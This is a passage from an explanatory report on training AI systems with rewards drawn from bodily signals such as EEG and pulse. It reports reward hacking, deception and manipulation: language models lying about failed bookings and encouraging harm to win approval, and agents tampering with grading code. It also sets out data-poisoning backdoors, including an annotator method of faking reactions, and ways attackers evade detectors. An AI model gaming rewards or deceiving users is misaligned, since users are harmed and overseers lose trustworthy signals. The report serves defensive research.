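The attacker needs 37.5% of the labels when they come from people's own choices, but only 26.5% when they come from the noisy decoder. As with error flags, a decoder's random mistakes reduce the share the attacker needs.

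These percentages are shares of the comparisons that matter to the attacker, which may be a tiny part of the dataset. Suppose a company collects 10,000 pairs and 100 of them concern one medicine. An attacker who wants the model to recommend that medicine would need to control about 27 labels, or 0.27% of the total. The real number could be higher or lower, because a reward model also generalises from other pairs. Even so, the overall percentage is a poor guide to how much harm an attacker can do.

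A secret trigger further reduces the honest evidence against the attacker's labels, because only the attacker has labelled pairs that contain it. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr demonstrated this with ordinary preference labels in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). They added a secret word to harmful requests and labelled the harmful answer as preferred. The trained language model then complied with harmful requests that contained the word.

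Rando and Tramèr found the reward model much easier to corrupt than the final language model. Poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to make the reward model unreliable when the trigger word was present, but about 5% had to be poisoned for the backdoor to survive the whole training process. A corrupted reward therefore does not always produce an equally corrupted policy. Theoretical work such as *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) studies how an attacker can use poisoned preferences to teach a chosen policy.

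If the calmer reaction decided the label, an annotator could plant this kind of backdoor without equipment by counting backwards in sevens while reading the harmless answer whenever the secret word appeared. The trigger would be in the text, so nobody would need to interfere with a sensor later. The annotator would need some control over which texts contain the word, which is plausible in projects where annotators write the prompts. They would also need to control their arousal reliably, which only some of the polygraph participants seem to have managed.

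### Does the number of poisoned examples matter more than the percentage?

In a 2025 experiment, Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave the larger models proportionally more text, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. This result challenges the usual practice of measuring poisoning as a percentage of the training data. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is a simpler behaviour than preferring a particular action.

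The result makes sense if the trigger is absent from the clean data, because extra clean text then contains nothing that contradicts the poisoned examples and does little to weaken their effect. The same reasoning applies to a pulse that never occurs in normal EEG. It applies less well to false rewards without a trigger, because each uncorrupted reward for the same action helps offset the false ones. In the two-movement example, doubling the number of uncorrupted trials doubles the number the attacker must control.

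Bagley and colleagues say that developers should assume the language-model result carries over to models trained on neural data, although there is no guarantee that it does. This is a sensible rule for deciding how carefully to check a dataset, since developers of these models rely on public EEG recordings. It is weaker as a prediction, because the EEG experiments varied the poisoning rate within each dataset rather than adding clean data to a fixed number of poisoned windows.

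The published rates allow a rough comparison with the 250 documents. In the pulse experiments, 1% of the P3 data was about 73 windows, and 4% of the feedback data was about 110. On imagined movements, 4% was about 161 windows, with a success rate of about 60%. These counts are of the same order of magnitude as 250, but that could easily be a coincidence, because the tasks, models and triggers all differed.

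The distinction matters most for large collections. If a few hundred bad windows were enough to corrupt a model trained on a million EEG windows from many laboratories, the model would be very exposed, since those windows would make up less than 0.1% of the data. The distinction hardly matters for a single user's calibration session. In a session of 600 windows, 250 poisoned ones would be over 40% of the data, and an attacker who could insert that many wouldn't need a subtle method.

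### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an attack on a complete system that learns from bodily signals. The EEG backdoor studies measure effects only up to the decoder's output, and the reward-poisoning studies use ordinary numerical rewards. The conclusion that a corrupted signal would corrupt the policy is therefore an inference from two separate sets of experiments.

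It is fairly safe to infer that a corrupted reading changes what a system learns when the decoded signal is its only reward. The system receives a number and cannot tell whether it came from a genuine reaction, a pulse on the wires or a person biting their tongue. If the false numbers favour the wrong action by enough, a system that learns properly will choose that action.

The inference is much less certain for systems researchers have built. Akinola and colleagues use brain feedback only to guide a robot's early exploration, then phase it out while the robot learns from a reward for reaching its goal. False feedback could delay the robot, or keep it away from the goal for so long that it learned nothing, but could less easily make it permanently prefer a bad route.

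Kim and colleagues' arm improved even with recordings from people whose decoders were weak, a result that remains unexplained. If the arm learned little from the content of the EEG, corrupting the EEG would also have little effect on what it learned, and an attack might fail for that reason.

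## Can the learner itself come to manipulate the person or the measurement?

A learner could in principle come to manipulate a person if its actions affect that person during training. None of the studies described here shows a learner manipulating someone to earn a reward based on physiological signals. But researchers have designed images and sentences that change people's brain responses, and language models have learned to deceive simulated users to win their approval.

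McDuff and Kapoor finished recording their drivers' pulse before the simulated car began to learn, so the car could not change it and could only exploit errors in a fixed prediction of it. In Gehrke and colleagues' study, participants felt every choice the haptic system made and their EEG supplied its next reward, so the system could, at least in theory, also have gained reward by changing the person.

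### Over-optimising a fixed reward model

Every reward model makes errors, and a learner that searches hard for high scores tends to find outputs that the model scores too highly. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. In the simplest case, the predicted reward is the true reward $X$ plus an unrelated random error $Z$, and both follow a bell curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that on average

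$$\text{true gain} = \text{predicted gain} \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the errors vary as much as the true rewards do, a route that scores 2 points above average is really only 1 point better, because part of its high score is luck.

Luck of this kind reduces the gain but never makes the true reward fall. In their experiments it did fall, so the errors must have involved more than luck of this kind. A likely reason is that hard optimisation leads to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data, and the model can make large errors on such outputs.

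Measuring this with people would have needed a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in their place. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and smaller reward models learned from most of them. The researchers then optimised language models against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. The gold score followed the curves

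$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's output probabilities have moved from the original's. The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly errors reduce it. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at 2.5 when $d$ is 5 and falls back to zero when $d$ is 10. The predicted reward keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that number would miss the decline.

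Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is good evidence for the shape of the curve. More labels reduced over-optimisation, but reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Datasets of bodily signals are often smaller than that. For example, Akinola and colleagues used 1,000 feedback labels. But the figure of 2,000 doesn't apply directly, because judging whether an arm nearly hit something is much easier than judging an essay.

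*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same curve in methods that have no separate reward model, such as the DPO that Harada and Oseki used. It used GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted well. Smaller models also relied more on simple features, such as answer length.

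Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given number of labels can support. In their theory, the average gain in true reward can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, $K$ is the permitted divergence ($d^2$), $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 1, the ceiling from the data is $3.9\sigma$ for 1,000 comparisons and $5.4\sigma$ for a million. A thousand times as much data therefore raises it by less than 40%. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the ceiling and risks exploiting errors.

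The theory assumes that comparing answers gives no information about any others. Real reward models do generalise, but the predicted pattern still closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Noisy labels don't change the ceiling, but they affect how close a learner can get to it. A designer with an hour of one person's EEG can therefore expect it to support only a modest amount of optimisation.

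Freezing the reward model doesn't protect everyone from manipulation, because even an accurate model can reward the wrong thing. Suppose recordings show that people's pulses settle whenever the cabin lights dim. If a reward model correctly learns this pattern, a car trained on it may learn to dim the lights before it overtakes too closely. The car could then manipulate its next passenger, though not the people already recorded. If the company records that passenger and retrains the reward model, the car's behaviour will still influence its own future reward, though more slowly.

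### Two routes to the same reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. This excludes gaming, which is reward hacking that leaves the process alone. McDuff and Kapoor's car gamed its reward in this sense by barely moving in order to stay safe.

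Tampering can affect the rule that turns information into a reward, or the information that the rule receives. Everitt and colleagues use "reward function tampering" to mean interference with the rule. This includes rewriting the program and feedback tampering, which *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) defines as influencing the users who train a learned reward model. As an example of tampering with the input, Everitt and colleagues describe a self-driving car that exploits a GPS fault to appear to have reached its destination. According to OpenAI, five of its AI agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code in July 2026, so interference with scoring channels in general is no longer hypothetical.

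For the robot arm that reaches for a cup, two causal routes lead from a movement to the reward:

- **Through the task:** movement → what happens to the cup and the vase → the person's judgement → brain response → decoder → reward
- **Around the task:** movement → the person's mood, arousal or attention → brain response → decoder → reward

Everitt and colleagues use diagrams like this to look for incentives. A learner can gain reward by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path from its actions to its reward. With a frozen reward model, no arrow runs from the arm to a living person, so the arm can't gain reward by influencing a person instead of doing the task. Using a live person creates that path, although the effect may be too weak to matter.

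This second route is input tampering when the decoder is fixed, because the decoder works as designed but the person's response no longer reflects what happened to the vase. It becomes feedback tampering if the person's reactions also recalibrate the decoder. Whether either label applies depends on what the designer wanted. *PulseRide* was supposed to influence the rider's heart rate, so that influence was not tampering.

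Using the body as a sensor may strengthen the learner's incentive to manipulate the measurement. Everitt and colleagues note that a learner has an incentive to keep its own observations accurate because it needs them to act well. This gives some protection when the reward function uses the same camera as the learner. A robot arm that steers by camera but is rewarded from EEG lacks that incentive to keep the EEG informative, because it doesn't use the EEG to steer.

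The table gives some behaviours that could increase the learner's reward without progress on the task. They are hypothetical, and none of the training experiments tested for them.

| Rewarded reading | What could produce it |
|---|---|
| No error response in the EEG | Distracting the viewer, or repeating a mistake until the viewer expects it |
| A tall pulse wave in the finger | Warming the hands, which widens their blood vessels |
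| Low skin conductance | Cooling the room, or boring the person |
| High skin conductance | A sudden loud noise |

Some manipulations would change the person's body without changing their opinion. For example, a car that controls its own heating could use it to raise a pulse-based reward even if the passenger thought no better of its driving.

A short calculation shows when such behaviour pays. Suppose that the arm's correct movements earn 0.7 points on average because the decoder wrongly flags 30% of them. The arm can also spend one movement on a distraction, which earns nothing itself but cuts the false alarms to 10% for the next 20 movements. The arm gives up 0.7 points now and gains

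$$0.2\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{20})$$

later. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9 the gain is 1.58 points, so the distraction pays. With $\gamma$ at 0.5 the gain is only 0.2 points, so it doesn't. If the distraction also cut the flags on near misses to 10%, the arm would no longer earn less for nearly hitting the vase, and the EEG would give it no reason to stay clear.

### Does an involuntary signal remove a safeguard?

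People who give feedback deliberately can withhold it or use it to object. For example, someone who notices that a chatbot is flattering them can press "thumbs down". Rewarding a system based on physiological signals saves people the effort of reporting, but it also removes this chance to object. If a car dims its lights to soothe a passenger and their pulse settles, the car gets its reward even if the passenger notices and strongly disapproves.

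People keep some power to protest when the system penalises arousal, because they can raise their arousal deliberately. An annoyed passenger could do this by counting backwards, as the polygraph participants did. People have much less power to protest when the system rewards arousal, because arousal is harder to suppress than to raise.

Fast, involuntary reactions to visible events are harder to influence with argument than ratings are. A chatbot may persuade a rater to accept a wrong answer, but a robot can't talk someone out of being startled by a falling vase. This gives bodily signals an advantage over ratings in some physical tasks.

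This point is weaker for language models, because the text that might persuade the reader is also what the reader's brain responds to. An argument can also change a person's goal, and so what their brain treats as an error. A system that convinced someone that the wrong cup was the right one could then pick up that cup without causing an error response. Being able to resist arguments also does not protect people against warmth, timing or noise, which they may find harder to recognise as manipulation than a dubious claim.

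### Images and sentences that change brain responses

A learner can manipulate a bodily signal only if its outputs can move that signal in a chosen direction. The clearest early evidence that this is possible comes from macaque monkeys. *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, 2019) used an artificial neural network model of the visual system to design images that would control activity in V4, an area midway along the brain's visual pathway. The images pushed the activity of chosen sites beyond its natural range. The method could also control whole groups of sites, though imperfectly.

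A later macaque study, *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, used live neural responses to choose which images to show next. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds while electrodes implanted in the visual cortex recorded a neuron or small group of neurons. The average firing rate was the image's score, and an optimiser used the scores to propose the next batch. The optimiser was very close to a learner with a biological reward, except that the experimenters wanted it to change the firing rate.

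Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) showed in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* that sentences can have a similar effect in people. Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses a large scanner to measure blood-oxygen changes throughout the brain. The researchers trained a model to predict the response of the brain's language areas from GPT-2 XL's internal representation of each sentence. They then searched about 1.8 million sentences for 250 predicted to produce a very strong response and 250 predicted to produce a very weak one.

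The table shows the responses of people whose data had not trained the model, compared with ordinary sentences.

| Test | Sentences meant to raise the response | Sentences meant to lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed order, 3 people | +85.7% | −97.5% |
| Grouped by type, 4 people | +12.9% | −56.6% |
| Sentences altered by software, mixed order, 2 people | +57% | No reduction |

The effect had the same direction in both tests of existing sentences, but its size differed greatly, so 85.7% shouldn't serve as a general measure of how far text can drive brain activity. The altered sentences in the last row probably failed because they often resembled lists of words, which the model hadn't been trained on. A search can therefore reach inputs for which the model's predictions no longer hold, as in reward over-optimisation.

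Tuckute and colleagues found that how strongly the brain's language areas responded to a sentence depended largely on how surprising it was and on its grammatical form. The sentences they chose to produce a strong response included "Turin loves me not, nor will", and those chosen to produce a weak one included "We were sitting on the couch". A chatbot rewarded for activity in these areas might learn to write strangely rather than well.

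Researchers have also used images to target particular areas of the human brain. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025), synthetic images had the intended effect in four of five visual areas in both people tested. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* extended the approach to a computer model of the amygdala, a deep brain region involved in emotion.

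Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroVolve*, then measured how the amygdalas of six new people responded to designed images. They altered 65 photographs with a predicted response near zero, changing each one to raise or lower the prediction. The images meant to raise the response clearly did so, and most of them showed faces with strong expressions, including smiles. The images meant to lower it had no statistically significant effect compared with the original type of photograph.

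The designed images were no more effective than the best natural photographs. This limits what the study shows about image generation but does little to reduce the concern about manipulation, because a system could get much the same effect by picking ordinary pictures of faces. Chen and colleagues also warn that their method may exploit errors in the brain model's predictions.

#### A loop with live EEG

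fMRI scanners are too big and expensive for everyday training, so EEG is the more relevant test. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MindPilot*, built a system that generates images, scores the EEG response to each one by its similarity to a target response, and uses the scores to choose new images. Most of their tests replaced the person with a network that predicts EEG from an image.

They also tested ten people live. Each person memorised a target image and then viewed a series of generated images guided by their EEG. Over ten rounds, people rated the images as increasingly similar to the target. The EEG scores also correlated with the ratings, but that analysis excluded four of the ten people because of poor recordings, with no documented numerical rule for exclusion.

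A second task aimed to make people feel more positive. Average ratings rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 (sad) to 1 (happy). The feedback in this task came from the ratings rather than the EEG, so the result doesn't show a learner steering someone's mood through their brain signals. The main results also don't compare the rise with a series of unoptimised images, so some of it could have come from repetition or from knowing the aim of the experiment.

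Li and colleagues note that quite different images can produce similar EEG responses. A learner rewarded for EEG responses may therefore have several ways to earn the same score, including some the designer wouldn't want.

Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues' adaptive spider is a clearer case of a learner steering a live bodily signal. It learned from people's skin conductance and raised it. This wasn't tampering, because the researchers had set anxiety as its goal. But the learner received only a number and a target, so it would have run the same way if a designer had mistaken the participants' sweating for enjoyment.

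### Learning to steer choices and win approval

Even if a signal can be manipulated, a learner won't necessarily discover how to do it in ordinary training. Evidence on this comes from systems that learned from people's behaviour. In 2020, Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan published a method for creating artificial opponents that steer human decisions. The method trains a neural network to model how people choose, then uses that model to find an opponent that pushes them towards a target behaviour. It worked in three experiments, in which people chose between actions, held back a response, or made decisions with a social partner. The experiments show that people's choices are predictable enough to exploit, but they don't show that a system with another goal would exploit them, because these opponents were designed to manipulate.

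Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) came closer to that question in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, where the models only had to earn approval. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained language model, talked to simulated users, and another language model decided whether each user would give a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained Llama on this feedback and repeated the process.

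Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted to hear that. The training covered only one or two turns of conversation, so this behaviour didn't require long-term planning. Training over as many as ten turns was unstable and didn't produce noticeably more harm.

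When only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave harmful answers only to them. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out bad conversations stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it then learned to steer users away from booking at all.

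The main weakness of this study is that the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The study therefore shows what a learner can do with exploitable feedback, but not how many real people would give such feedback. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

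These results are relevant to bodily rewards because the incentive is the same. The learner scores higher if it can change the response, and the score does not distinguish a good answer from a successful trick. Williams and colleagues argue that paid annotators are harder to target than users, because the model usually has no information about who will judge an answer. Bodily rewards may be riskier than annotators' ratings because the system often needs calibration for each person, so its developer may well give the learner access to a personal profile or let it adapt to one individual.

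### How much practice would manipulation take?

Most of the EEG training experiments replayed stored recordings, so their learners could not influence anyone. In the live haptic and spider experiments, the learner often made about 30 choices or fewer.

The formula for the number of tries a learner needs with a noisy decoder gives a rough idea of whether that is enough. Suppose a soothing movement triggers false alarms 10% of the time and an ordinary one 30% of the time. The learner would need about 30 tries of each before the difference reached two standard errors. If a subtler trick cut false alarms only from 30% to 28%, it would need about 4,100 tries of each. One person in a laboratory is therefore unlikely to teach a system anything but crude tricks, while a product that pools data from 10,000 users could collect enough tries for a subtle one in a day.

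These figures are optimistic for the learner because they assume that it compares only two behaviours and that the effect is immediate. A trick that works a minute later, or only after several steps, would be much harder to discover. Habituation is a further complication. If a person would have calmed down anyway, a learner rewarded for calm may still reinforce whatever it was doing at the time, and this could look like manipulation in the reward records.

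## Which defences carry over to training?

Most defences from physiological computing still help when a bodily signal is used as a reward, but they mainly test whether the signal is genuine. They can't stop a dishonest annotator or a manipulative learner from producing a genuine reaction for the wrong reason. Limiting how far the signal can change the final policy protects against outsiders, annotators and learners, but it also reduces an honest person's influence.

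### What changes when a signal trains a system

A speller has to turn brain activity into a letter within seconds, and the user can see and delete a wrong letter. Training differs from this kind of control in four ways, two of which make defence easier and two harder.

A developer can hold back a recorded session and check all of it before the learner receives any reward. This leaves time for slow checks and lets the developer combine weak evidence from hundreds of time windows. The developer can also ask the person to watch the clip again and rate it, although a second viewing can't repeat their first reaction.

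On the other hand, errors accumulate in training because a false reward stays in the learner's stored experience, which an algorithm like Kim and colleagues' reuses many times. The false reward's effect on the policy remains even after someone deletes the recording. The learner may also adapt to the check, as a booking model did when Williams and colleagues filtered its training conversations.

### Making the decoder harder to fool

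Adversarial training adds altered signals, with their correct labels, to the decoder's training data. At each step, the software looks for the small disturbance that does the most damage and then adjusts the decoder to withstand it:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{|\delta| \le \varepsilon} L\big(C_\theta(X+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $C_\theta$ is the decoder with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\delta$ is a disturbance that changes each voltage by at most $\varepsilon$. As in the gradient-sign method, $L$ is the loss for a window $X$ with label $y$.

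Wu and colleagues estimate that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as much computation as ordinary training. That is manageable for EEG decoders, which can be tiny, but adversarial training also often makes a decoder less accurate on clean signals. Chen, Wang and Wu (2024) measured this in *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy*, using recordings of four imagined movements. The accuracy of EEGNet, a network with only 1,676 parameters in their version, fell from 61% to 57%.

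When they aligned the recordings before adversarial training, accuracy instead rose to between 65% and 73%, depending on the size of the disturbances used in training. EEG varies between sessions in its strength and in how the electrodes vary together. For a session of $N$ windows $X_n$, the software calculates the average pattern $\bar{R}$ and removes it:

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} X_n X_n^{\top}, \qquad \tilde{X}_n = \bar{R}^{-1/2} X_n.$$

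The table shows EEGNet's balanced accuracy on two datasets of brain responses to target stimuli. Of the data in the study, these are the closest to the responses that researchers use as rewards. The attack combined four methods and could change each voltage by up to a twentieth of the signal's standard deviation.

| Training method | First dataset, clean | First dataset, attacked | Second dataset, clean | Second dataset, attacked |
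|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61% | 44% | 85% | 35% |
| Adversarial only | 61% | 50% | 84% | 70% |
| Alignment only | 67% | 39% | 84% | 67% |
| Alignment and adversarial | 69% | 60% | 86% | 80% |

For a reward, the most important question is whether the decoder's balanced accuracy $B$ stays above 50% under attack. If the decoder flags wrong movements at rate $a$ and right ones at rate $b$, the right movement's lead is $a - b = 2B - 1$. On the first dataset, the attack turns the ordinary decoder's lead of 0.23 into a deficit of 0.12, so a learner would come to prefer the wrong movement. With alignment and adversarial training, the attack only shrinks the lead from 0.38 to 0.20, which would slow learning but not reverse it. If the decoder is equally accurate on both kinds of window, the learner would need about 50 tries of each movement, instead of 12, for the lead to reach two standard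 errors.

The results in the last row are partly due to stronger adversarial training. On the first dataset, Chen and colleagues trained with larger disturbances when they had aligned the data than when they had not. With disturbances of equal size, alignment improved accuracy on undisturbed data by nine points but left accuracy under attack about the same.

The test attack was also half the size of the one Zhang and Wu used on responses to feedback, and it altered signals after alignment. An attacker who changes the raw signal could distort the alignment as well. The decoders were tested on later sessions from the same people, and Chen and colleagues leave testing on new people to future work. Adversarial training also does not protect against poisoned labels, because it treats every label as correct.

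#### Detecting altered windows

In *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Chen and Wu (2022) tried three ways to detect altered windows, using the same feedback recordings that Zhang and Wu had attacked. One method switches off random parts of the decoder several times and measures how much its output varies. Another measures how far a window lies from the typical example of its class. The third, local intrinsic dimensionality, compares the distances between a window and its neighbours in a batch, because altered windows tend to lie in regions where the data varies in more directions.

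Each detector's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen altered window as more suspicious than a clean one, so guessing scores 50%. The best method for each network scored between 93% and almost 100% against gradient attacks by attackers who knew the decoder fully. Against attackers who had to use a substitute decoder, local intrinsic dimensionality scored only 57% to 79%, and the other two methods often scored close to 50%.

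Attacks through a substitute are harder to detect, which Chen and Wu suggest is because they are weaker. Weakness can't be the whole explanation, since one of these attacks reduced EEGNet's balanced accuracy to 14% and the best detector still scored just 77%. Detectors can also fail on an unfamiliar kind of attack. The disagreement method scored 23% to 31% when trained on one kind of attack and tested on another, so it usually ranked clean windows as more suspicious than altered ones.

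Offline checking makes a weak detector much more useful because the developer can average its suspicion scores over a whole session. Suppose an attacker alters 200 of a session's 1,000 windows, and the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for clean and altered windows. A detector that scores 77% would misclassify many individual windows, but the session's average suspicion score would be more than six standard errors above its usual level. The developer would need clean recordings from the same person to know that level. Averaging doesn't help against an attacker who alters only a handful of windows containing a trigger.

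Attackers who know the detector are a more serious problem, because they can search for a disturbance that fools both the detector and the decoder. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) reports that such attackers evaded its detector on 67% of a sample of handwritten digits. Chen and Wu did not test such attackers on EEG. A remote annotator could learn about a detector just by noticing which sessions the company refuses to pay for.

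Combining the two defences makes sense because a robust decoder forces an attacker to use larger disturbances, which are easier to detect. *SAFE* (2026), a paper on secure training for brain-computer interfaces, cites work by Gunawardena and colleagues in which the combination improved robustness to attackers who could only query the decoder. But a learner that soothes or distracts the viewer adds no disturbance to the signal, so neither defence would work against it.

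### Checking that the signal comes from a live body

A heartbeat produces an electrical signal, a pressure wave and a change in the amount of blood in the skin. If someone fakes one of these, it should not match the others. Wu and colleagues describe a method by Cai and Venkatasubramanian that used arterial blood pressure to check the shape of an ECG. It detected even subtle changes with over 90% accuracy in healthy people and patients. Karimian and colleagues proposed checking an ECG against heart-rate variability or the time a pulse takes to reach the skin.

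This defence suits training well because a 20-minute session at 70 beats per minute contains 1,400 heartbeats, which lets a developer look for small but persistent mismatches. It should catch an annotator who wears a real ECG sensor and puts a fake pulse in front of the watch. It would be less effective against someone who generates both signals from the same false heartbeat. Zhang, Li and colleagues have shown that software can generate fake ECG and PPG signals.

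No other signal tracks an ErrP this closely, since someone can notice a robot's mistake without any clear change in pulse. A system could compare blinks on video with the electrical traces that blinks leave in the EEG. That would link the EEG to the person on camera, but it wouldn't show what they think of the robot. Consistency tests also fail to catch someone who bites their tongue, because the arousal is real and affects several signals together.

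Liveness tests check that a signal comes from a living person who is present. The wrist detection in the watches that Wang and colleagues fooled is a weak example. Identity tests also check who the person is. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, Tapal and Bagley (2026) attacked EEG identity tests by altering stolen recordings, without any knowledge of the system. Using six public datasets, they found that some identification methods were much more vulnerable than others.

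A training system could use an unpredictable challenge, such as making part of the screen flicker at a random rate and checking that the EEG contains the same rhythm. A stored recording would fail this test. But the square-wave attack on spellers worked by adding such a rhythm, so a forger who could see the screen might pass.

Encrypted and authenticated sensors protect the signal after measurement. Encryption stops eavesdroppers from reading the data, and authentication reveals whether someone has changed it or replaced the sensor. Bagley and colleagues recommend giving each device a unique credential during manufacture. The computer sends the device a challenge that it can answer only with the matching secret key. A stronger version derives the key from tiny physical variations in the chip, so the manufacturer never has to record it. They also recommend tamper-evident packaging and devices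 that accept only software with a valid signature.

These measures should stop most Bluetooth attacks and many counterfeits, and developers should use them whatever the signal is for. But the device signs whatever reaches its electrodes, including a false ECG from a music player or a radio signal picked up by the wires. Authentication also does nothing against a manipulative learner, because the device would sign the genuine EEG of someone the learner had just distracted.

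### Checking the person's reactions

Training allows other checks that use the person's behaviour as well as the signal. No one appears to have tested the four checks below on a system that learns from bodily signals, so the figures are calculations that assume a decoder that flags 70% of wrong movements and 30% of right ones.

#### Planted errors

A planted error is a deliberate mistake that should evoke an ErrP. Experimenters already use such mistakes to calibrate decoders. To use them as a check, the developer would mix them into the session at random and keep the resulting rewards out of training. If a robot's mistake could break something, the developer could show a video clip of the mistake instead.

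Suppose a session contains 20 planted errors and passes if the decoder flags at least 10. An attentive person would fail about 2% of the time. Someone watching a film on another screen would pass about 5% of the time, if the decoder flags 30% of their windows regardless of what the robot does. If the decoder instead flagged 55% of wrong movements and 45% of right ones, telling the two people apart as reliably would take nearly 400 planted errors. Frequent errors would also become less surprising, which might weaken the response.

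Planted errors should expose inattention, broken sensors and any fake signal unrelated to the task. If the developer also checks responses to movements known to be correct, the two checks together should expose an annotator who has secretly chosen the wrong goal. Even together, these checks won't catch an annotator who reacts honestly to everything except the one behaviour they want to promote.

Planted errors could reveal some manipulation by the learner. If a robot has repeated a mistake until its viewer expects it, the viewer's response to planted copies of that mistake should be weaker than at the start of the session. The check works best if the learner can't tell planted errors from ordinary events and gains nothing from the result. A learner rewarded for passing the check might keep viewers alert to the planted mistakes while dulling their response to others.

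#### Audits against explicit ratings

Ratings can test what a person's reaction means, whereas planted errors test only whether the person reacts. The system would occasionally ask "Was that good or bad?" and compare the answer with the decoder's reading. This could separate surprise from disapproval, which sensor security cannot do.

Suppose a car has learned to dim its lights before close overtaking. The decoder classifies 90% of these overtakes as approved, but passengers approve of only 70%. One hundred passenger ratings of this behaviour would have a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so the 20-point gap would be obvious. If the ratings were instead spread evenly over all driving, only two or three might cover close overtakes, too few to reveal the gap. The developer should therefore ask passengers most often about behaviour that has become more common during training.

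Audit ratings should stay out of the reward, so that the learner has no direct incentive to influence them. Even then, a developer who retrains the system until it passes the audit may select a policy that happens to fool the raters. A dishonest annotator asked to rate their own reactions can lie again, so someone else has to watch the clip.

#### Averaging across people

If several people watch the same event, the developer can use the median of their scores or a majority vote, so one extreme reading has little effect. With scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and a fake 1.0, the mean is 0.44 but the median is still 0.3.

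Noisy decoders weaken this protection. If five annotators' decoders are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. That falls to 65% if one annotator always produces the wrong reading, and to 34% if two do. Two dishonest people out of five could make the label wrong most of the time, even though the honest ones are in the majority.

Averaging also assumes that the errors are independent, but a backdoor in a shared decoder would affect every honest person who uses it, and a trick the learner uses to soothe people could work on all of them. Averaging doesn't work for a wheelchair or a car with one passenger, and it removes the individual differences that a personal system is supposed to learn.

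#### Data provenance

A provenance record lists who made each recording, when, and with which device and decoder version. Digital signatures can show whether anyone has changed the file since. Wu and colleagues call for checks on the integrity of data and models before developers reuse them for new people or tasks, where poisoning is a particular risk.

Signatures are mainly useful for training when a developer later discovers that one laboratory or annotator supplied bad data, because the developer can then remove everything from that source and retrain. Without the signatures, the developer might know that the policy was corrupt but not which rewards to remove. A signature can't show that the original labels were honest.

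### Limiting what the signal can change

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to a task's own reward to speed up learning, but it can easily change what the system learns. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which an agent was supposed to ride a bicycle to a goal. Instead, it rode in a loop to collect the extra reward repeatedly.

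In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues proved that one form of shaping avoids this. It uses a potential, $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every situation. The extra reward for moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ is

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the same discount factor as in the task. Over $T$ steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

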